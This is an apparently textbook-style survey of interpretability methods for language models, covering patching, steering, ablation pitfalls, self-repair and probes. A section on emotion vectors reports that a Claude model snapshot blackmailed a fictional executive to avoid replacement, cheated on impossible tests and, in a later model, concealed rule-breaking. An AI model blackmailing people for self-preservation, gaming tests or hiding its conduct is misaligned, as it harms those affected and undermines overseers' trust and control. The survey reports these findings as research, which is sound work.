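- **Direct effect.** Remove A's contribution but hold B at 2. The logit difference falls from 6 to 2, so the effect is 4.
- **Indirect effect.** Keep A's own 4 in the sum, but let B respond as if A were gone. The difference falls from 6 to 4, so the effect is 2.
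- **Total effect.** Remove A and let B respond. The difference falls from 6 to 0, so the effect is 6.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because B responds in proportion to A, but in a real network they may not. Tan and colleagues hold every other component at its clean value, so their version of activation patching measures a direct effect. Other researchers use "activation patching" for a procedure that lets later layers respond, which measures a total effect.

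Path patching limits the swap to a chosen route. To find out how much A contributes through B, researchers record A's output on the corrupted input. They then run the clean input, feeding the recorded output only to B while the rest of the network receives A's clean output. Any change in the answer must have come through B. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, counted a head's effect as direct if it reached the output without passing through another attention head, even if it passed through MLP blocks. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which components a study counts as intermediate steps.

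### Steering

Steering adds something to the activations instead of taking it away:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

If adding a direction produces a behaviour, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as evidence that the direction is sufficient for the behaviour in that context. This doesn't show that the direction is necessary. For example, a model might talk about war whenever we amplify one feature, and still talk about war when we remove it.

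The strength of steering is hard to choose, because weak steering may do nothing and strong steering may turn the text into nonsense. To compare features fairly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjust the strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities shift by a fixed amount. Both steering and ablation can also put the network into states it would never reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing many prompts and comparing the results with controls.

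### Swapping one neuron's value

Huang and colleagues used swaps to test the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method, the interchange intervention, requires a task that depends on the labelled concept and that the model always gets right. They illustrate it with a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
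2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the recorded activation. Let everything else run as usual.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

The score is the share of input pairs for which the answer follows the swapped value.

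A single neuron may carry only part of a concept, so Huang and colleagues tested groups. They chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of the labels. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, then swapped progressively larger groups, from the top 1% and top 6% up to the whole layer. For comparison, they also swapped random neurons and the neurons whose activations most closely followed the concept's words in the test sentences.

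On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than those chosen by their activations. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons causally carried the described concepts.

Swapping all the MLP neurons together changed the answers on every task, most strongly in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

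Success on even one task is strong evidence for a label, but failure is weaker evidence against it, because the neuron might matter for a task that nobody tried. The test also counts only swaps that produce exactly the expected answer, so it would miss a neuron that made 2001 more likely without making it the most likely answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to assign roles to a group of attention heads, working backwards from the output. They first found three heads that directly raised the score of the correct name. They then looked for the heads that determined where those three attended, and for the heads that those depended on in turn. In total, they identified 26 heads and grouped them into seven classes.

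According to their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to turn attention away from "John", and the last group copies the name that remains. The evidence for each class differs, as does the amount of interpretation in its description:

| Class | What the experiments tested | What remained interpretation or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Patching their direct path to the output lowers the preference for "Mary"; their weights copy names in over 95% of samples | Whether copying names is their main role in other kinds of text |
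| Negative Name Mover | Patching them raises the preference for "Mary"; they lower the score of names they attend to | They help the model to hedge its guesses |
| S-Inhibition | Patching what they send to the Name Movers makes those heads attend more to the first "John" | Why they attend to the second "John" |
| Duplicate Token | They attend to an earlier copy of the same token, even in random text | How their weights detect the match |
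| Previous Token | They attend mainly to the token before, and the Induction heads depend on them | How fully their weights fit the standard account of induction |
| Induction | They continue repeated patterns in random text | How they come to signal a position in this task |
| Backup Name Mover | They directly affect the output once the Name Movers are gone | They result from a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network |

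Wang and colleagues tested whether the Duplicate Token and Induction heads pass on which name was repeated or where in the sentence it first stood. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. When the position information differed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. When the names differed but the positions stayed the same, it fell less than 8% as much. The experiment made the description of these heads' role more precise by showing that they mainly pass on the name's position.

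The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on finding a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness by trial and error.

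When the researchers replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the 26 heads in the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. However, they left the MLP blocks in place, and the model can't do the task without them. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. After they removed some of these sets, the circuit's logit difference was as much as 3.09 away from the full model's, so the circuit leaves out heads that the model can use.

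### Replacing Texas with California

More recent work has applied similar tests to sparse features in commercial models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised the whole association.

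The researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features replace the MLP neurons. They traced which features influenced one another on this prompt and manually grouped those with related meanings. One group appeared to represent Texas. They chose the groups and labels before running any interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

They then intervened in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group and led the model to name other state capitals. Inhibiting a group labelled "say a capital" led to answers that weren't capitals. For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a corresponding "California" group. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

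The swap is strong evidence that the answer passes through something that differs between the two states and determines which capital the model names. It doesn't test everything the label "Texas" suggests. These features might also respond to Texan companies or sports teams, or have other effects in other texts, and the researchers describe their short labels as very rough. To inhibit the features, they also went further than removing them and set them to a negative multiple of their original activation.

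The experiment also does not rule out memorisation. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successful cases.

A component's role may also depend on where in the text it is active. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. When researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. Describing the "rabbit" feature as "represents the word rabbit" leaves out an important part of its role, which is to help the model choose a rhyme before writing the line.

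### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues assigned roles to directions that influence much broader behaviour. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral texts.

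The researchers steered the model with these vectors in several settings. In one, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. In another, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In a third, the researchers tested whether the model would cheat on seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass.

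In the table, strength is a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream vector. A negative strength pushes away from the emotion.

| Behaviour | Vector and strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of steered activities | blissful, +0.5 | Up 212 points on average |
| Rating of steered activities | hostile, +0.5 | Down 303 points on average |
| Blackmailing the executive | none | 22% of runs |
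| Blackmailing the executive | desperate, +0.05 | 72% |
| Blackmailing the executive | calm, −0.05 | 66% |
| Blackmailing the executive | desperate, −0.05, or calm, +0.05 | 0% |
| Cheating on the tests | desperate, from −0.1 to +0.1 | From about 5% to about 70% |
| Cheating on the tests | calm, from −0.1 to +0.1 | From about 65% to about 10% |

The blackmail experiments used an earlier snapshot of the model because the released version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone. The percentages therefore measure the vectors' influence in that snapshot and are little evidence of how often the released model would blackmail someone.

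Whether an emotion was positive or negative did not always predict its effect on behaviour. Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Steering towards anger increased it at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering towards happy, loving or calm made the model more inclined to agree with users who held unlikely beliefs, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher in those conversations.

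In these interventions, adding each vector clearly changed what the model did. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret each vector as a representation of an emotion concept that leads the model to act as a person with that emotion might. They call this having "functional emotions" and say it doesn't imply subjective experience.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes another reading of the same results, in which the model may represent situations, such as being under pressure with few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would partly line up with the representation of the situation. Steering with that vector would then work even if emotion played no part in the mechanism.

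Peiris cites as evidence that steering towards desperation made the model cheat more without any visible desperation in its text. This isn't decisive, because a desperate person can also stay composed. A more puzzling case comes from Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that they were tracking the situation of presenting finished work. Peiris proposes separating the two readings by applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its rule-breaking. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were strongly active, something other than emotion would be driving the behaviour.

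The steering results matter more because emotions are easy to decode from text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. The original stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used stories another researcher had generated from the same instructions, which banned the emotion's name and its synonyms. Averaging the word vectors in a story identified the correct one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Accurate decoding is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions as such.

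Word averages can't reproduce every finding, though. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, the model's "terrified" vector became more active at dangerous doses. Word averages also can't explain why adding a vector changes the model's behaviour.

### Descriptions based on outputs

Researchers can also generate role descriptions automatically from a component's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two such methods with the usual labels based on top-activating texts. In VocabProj, a language model is given the tokens that a feature most promotes and suppresses, according to the vocabulary projection, and describes what they have in common. TokenChange instead intervenes on the feature, running 32 short passages through the network with the feature fixed at a high value, and describes the tokens whose scores change most on average.

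The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

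Labels based on inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15–30%. TokenChange's advantage on the output test is partly built in, because both the method and the test amplify the feature. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has since used the same two tests to evaluate a newer labelling method.

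The researchers also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear connection. For example, one feature responded to notable places, organisations and events, but promoted words about identity and self-reflection.

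Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Some sparse autoencoder features appear dead because they never activate on any text in a large collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output descriptions and the associated tokens to write prompts for 1,850 of these features. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers, and a single token was often enough to activate a feature.

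These methods work less well for roles that are hard to express in words, such as tracking a token's position. VocabProj is also weaker in early layers because it measures only direct effects. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore described features in early layers by the texts that activate them and features in later layers by the tokens they promote.

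Later studies have also found features whose effects are hard to predict from their input labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee". The feature's activation and its steering effect both centred on the token "coff", which also begins the word "coffin". A feature labelled as referring to pigeons activated in suitable contexts, but steering with it had unexpected or incoherent effects.

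*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research on their own, found a similar gap. One task was to find a feature for Portuguese. Many of the features the agents submitted clearly distinguished Portuguese text from other text, but only a small fraction reliably made the model write in Portuguese.

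## Why can removing a component mislead about its role?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so the researchers could check whether the methods led to a correct explanation.

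In one experiment, researchers removed transistors one at a time from a chip and checked whether it could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing certain others stopped only one game, which could mislead us into calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

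The experiment was sound, since the simulation is deterministic and each removal was clean. The game cannot start without that transistor. But Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that this is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of the addition of two binary digits. The transistor may seem specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games don't need the same operation. In Cummins's terms, the label only repeats the name of the capacity we want to explain. Jonas and Kording suggest that a narrower task, such as having the chip repeat one mathematical operation, would have made the removals more informative.

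Language models present the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition and the "Mary and John" sentences, in five models. Removing a task's own set usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but removing another task's set did about as much damage as removing its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding the sets and 5.4 with another. The sets consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything.

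A random control can therefore show that a set of components matters, but showing that it matters specifically for one task requires a comparison with other tasks. Li and Subramani found much more specific sets when they worked with single neurons. But these sets varied so much between examples of the same task that the recurring neurons typically made up only about 4% of each example's set.

### Later components can make up for the loss

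Removing an important component can also have little effect. For example, Wang and colleagues' Backup Name Movers can take over when we remove the main Name Movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played.

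Removing a component can understate its role because later layers may compensate for the loss. Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred token with the total effect of removing that layer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that had been lowering the token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

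Chinchilla shows self-repair even though its developers trained it without dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backup heads, but self-repair must have at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They define self-repair as follows:

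self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is the self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed this effect, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and gave the correct token a higher score than it had before the removal.

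Part of this self-repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by less, so every remaining contribution grows even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

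Their results also suggest that "backup" describes the Backup Name Movers poorly. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names even in the intact model. They also start copying names when given the version of the residual stream that the main Name Movers normally read. They seem to have the same ability as the main heads, which usually act first in Wang and colleagues' sentences.

Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with the effect of removing it. They can also hold the LayerNorm scale fixed, or remove the suspected substitutes at the same time. The repair is usually incomplete, so the most important components tend to stand out anyway, but borderline ones may be misclassified if researchers use a threshold.

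Self-repair makes a near-zero result hard to interpret. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table from labelled examples. In one test, the value to predict was a × b + c. Two heads in the first layer were equally selective in what they attended to, each scoring 0.22 on a scale from 0 (all attention on one place) to 1 (attention evenly spread). Removing one of them, Head 2, had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head in the model. Removing the other, Head 0, had almost no effect.

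From attention alone, we would have judged these two heads equally important. Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention doesn't make a head necessary. But we would see the same near-zero effect if later layers compensated for Head 0's removal, so it may still contribute in the intact model. The result for Head 2 also depended on the task. On a second artificial dataset, its largest effect was at layer 16 instead of the first layer.

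### Some components work against the answer

Removing a component sometimes improves performance, as with Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Mover heads. These heads may still do something valuable on other text, so the improvement does not show that they are useless or broken.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested what these two heads respond to by replacing their input from the Name Movers with activations from sentences containing three different names. In the intact model, the heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, they attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with average differences of 0.08 and 0.0006. This suggests that they suppress a name because earlier heads have already promoted it. They do lower the score of the right answer on this task, but as a side effect of that more general role.

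Suppression also makes other components look less important. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If we remove the early component, the later one has nothing to suppress and stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. This small drop can be mistaken for self-repair.

An overall score can also hide opposing effects. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to hijack a language model. Some heads pushed the classifier towards the verdict "injection" and others towards "benign". Removing the six heads that their measure ranked highest for correctly detected attacks reduced correct detections by 257 in a test set of 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. The classifier also correctly recognised 50 more benign prompts. The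 F1 score fell by only 0.014. Bouger and colleagues suspect that other components compensated, but they didn't test this. Reporting the direction of each head's effect and the results for each class reveals such opposing changes.

### Values that the network never produces

Ablating a component can put a network into unnatural states that it was not trained to handle, so its behaviour in those states may reveal little about the component's normal role. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that adding random noise to the input can also create such states.

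Rushing and Nanda found a clear example in the small model Pythia-160M. They zeroed the output of a head in the last attention layer, where only LayerNorm could respond to the removal. The correct token's score sometimes rose, even on tokens where the head had been supporting it. For another head, they measured how often removal shrank the residual stream, causing LayerNorm to amplify everything else. This happened on all the tokens tested when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% with its average output, and on 90.66% with its output on unrelated text.

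Replacing a component's output with its average can introduce a value that the component never produces. For example, the average might be 5 for a component that always outputs either 0 or 10. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen by optimisation, but the component may never output that value either. Resampling uses the component's output on another input, so the value is one it does produce, but it may still conflict with the rest of the network's activations. Researchers can at least check whether a conclusion depends on the replacement. Li and Subramani, for example, repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

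### Errors in the code and the score

A coding error can make even a simple ablation remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in an existing program for removing heads from GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, and the model joins their outputs into one long vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. The program set a slice of the vector to zero after this mixing, when no slice belonged to a single head any more.

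Suppose there are only two heads, with outputs 3 and 1, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head correctly means setting its output to zero before the matrix mixes them, which gives 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1. Setting the sum to zero after mixing gives 0 and 2, which is not what the layer would produce with either head removed.

Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task. The prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The 144 heads' effects under the wrong procedure were almost uncorrelated with their effects under the correct one (0.057), and the two procedures shared none of their five most important heads. A short automated test can catch this mistake by checking that the ablation changes only the chosen head's output before mixing.

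The choice of score also matters. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison. At 0%, accuracy can't fall any further. Near 100%, it can stay the same even when the model loses much of its confidence, because an answer whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6 is still the model's first choice. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which can change in both cases.

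To avoid choosing heads that looked important by chance, Huang selected the top five on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. On the new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random groups of five heads and 0.051 for groups from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the 1,000 groups of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the selected heads.

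These controls make it very unlikely that the effect was due to chance, but the heads might still be doing something that every task needs. Removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139, but about 8% of the random groups showed at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random groups matched or exceeded it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads had a clearly larger effect on copying. For GPT-2, the evidence supports calling the five heads important for copying, but not specialised for it. All the removals set the heads' outputs to zero, so some of the effect could also come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state.

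### The subspace illusion

Activation patching avoids some of these problems, but it has one of its own when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. They replace only the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

new activation = old activation + (p′ − p) × v

Here v is a unit vector, p is the old activation's coordinate along v, and p′ is the same coordinate for the activation on the other input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce the answer.

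The illusion combines two directions that would not change the output if patched separately. One is disconnected: it varies with the input but has no effect on later parts of the network. The other is dormant: it could change the output but stays constant across the inputs being compared. The activation's coordinate along a diagonal between them varies with the input because of the disconnected part. Patching along this diagonal therefore moves the activation in both directions, which switches on the dormant one.

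Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input, x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third passes x to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run where the input was 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
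|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first and second units in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works as well as patching the third unit, but only because it sets the second unit to 2, a value no input produces. Patching both units in full has no effect, since the second unit then gets its usual value of 0.

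The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. In an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, they found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole block increased the preference by 8%.

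They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed these checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. Patching only the part of the direction that the Name Movers can read reduced the preference by 127.5%, and patching the whole stream at that point reduced it by 123.6%. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch as easily, and checking what writes to a direction and what reads from it.

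Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the real carrier of the signal. The output depends on a weighted sum of the second and third units, so some combinations of the two cancel out. Part of the third unit's direction lies along such a combination. If we remove that part and patch what remains, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would also count as an illusion under this test.

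Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP block made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this point in their paper. They argue that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

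The two groups agree on what the patches do to the output but disagree about whether the MLP block really represents the order of the names. Wu and colleagues think these directions reflect how the network actually represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two opposing signals that normally cancel out, and that in the small network, a change of coordinates would make the diagonal look like the real carrier. They consider cancelling signals unlikely in GPT-2, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that finding such a direction reveals little about what the block learned in training.

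Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a check that doesn't require settling this dispute. They compare the effect of patching every learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, patching the diagonal adds 4 to the output, patching the perpendicular diagonal subtracts 4, and patching both units in full changes nothing.

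Distributed alignment search often selects such parts because its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. On one set of film reviews, the direction it learned moved a small model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not by itself stronger evidence. By their measure, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has some excess, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

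## What evidence together supports a claim about a role?

Ablation and patching can each mislead, so researchers usually support a role description with several kinds of evidence. They often combine an ablation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the input from a network's activations. Suppose a probe can predict from a head's activation whether a prompt asks for addition or subtraction, and removing the head damages the model's arithmetic. These findings together don't establish that the head passes the requested operation on to the rest of the network, because both could be true even if it doesn't.

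### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that an activation encodes information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could read the input without error from the disconnected unit in Makelov and colleagues' small network, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

The probe may also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Because an activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, a large enough probe could memorise that "cat" is a noun even if ELMo did not represent nouns.

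To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used that label for every occurrence of the word. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

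| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise almost any set of labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because the word itself is easier to identify there.

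Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model itself to produce the labels. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. It therefore looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels, since each label depends only on the word, which the representation does encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many arbitrary word-label pairs then gets a worse score, and researchers don't have to tune the probe's size first.

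Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 review. Researchers now adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a successful patch. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The controls therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

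Controls like these can rule out particular shortcuts, but even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the network uses the information. Ablating the one direction that a probe found doesn't settle this either (*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, 2026), because the same information may be readable from other directions.

### When probes and interventions disagree

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026). They gave five open models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They found the attention heads that mattered for this task, then ranked the neurons within those heads, where a "neuron" is one coordinate of a head's output.

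The causal ranking measured how much the correct answer's log-probability fell when the researchers set a neuron to zero. The correlational ranking measured how much information a neuron's activation gave about whether the prompt was one of these questions or an ordinary one. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of the five models, Qwen3.5-4B. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. For Qwen3-8B, one of those three, the top neurons had to be in the same head because only one head had passed the earlier checks.

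A neuron can be an unreliable signal even when the rankings agree. A detector built on the Qwen3.5-4B neuron separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on new examples from the original source, scoring 1.000. Its score fell to 0.535, where 0.5 is chance, when the test used internet records from another source and trivia questions as the ordinary prompts. Detectors built from whole heads scored at least 0.971 on the same data in all five models. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the signal. They ran the experiment once per model, so one in five is only a rough estimate of how often such rankings agree.

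### Four tests of an attention head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass the usual tests also carry an operation that works in another prompt. The study used four tests, each of which supports a different claim:

| Test | Procedure | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero at every token | The behaviour depends on the head |
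| Decodability | Predict the type of task from the head's activation | The head's activation encodes the task |
| Repair within the same prompt | Remove the head, then restore its original activation at some of the tokens | The model needs the head at those tokens |
| Transfer to another prompt | Move the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The activation carries the operation into a new context |

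The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. Quirke wrote five main families of 25 questions each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. A sixth family, on factual recall, served as a control. The full transfer test, with its controls, covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and main family, including every model and every main family at least once. We don't know what the test would have found in the other combinations.

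Quirke measured necessity by the fall in the correct answer's log-probability, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A head or group of heads was selective if removing it did more damage to one family than to any other. The search covered 18 combinations, including the factual questions, and found a clearly selective group of five heads in 13 of them.

A simple probe identified the question family from the activations of these heads with 76–93% accuracy. But heads chosen at random from the same layers separated the families as well or better, so decodability gave no reason to prefer the selected heads.

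For repair, Quirke first removed a head everywhere, then restored its activation either where the model reads the prompt or where it produces the answer:

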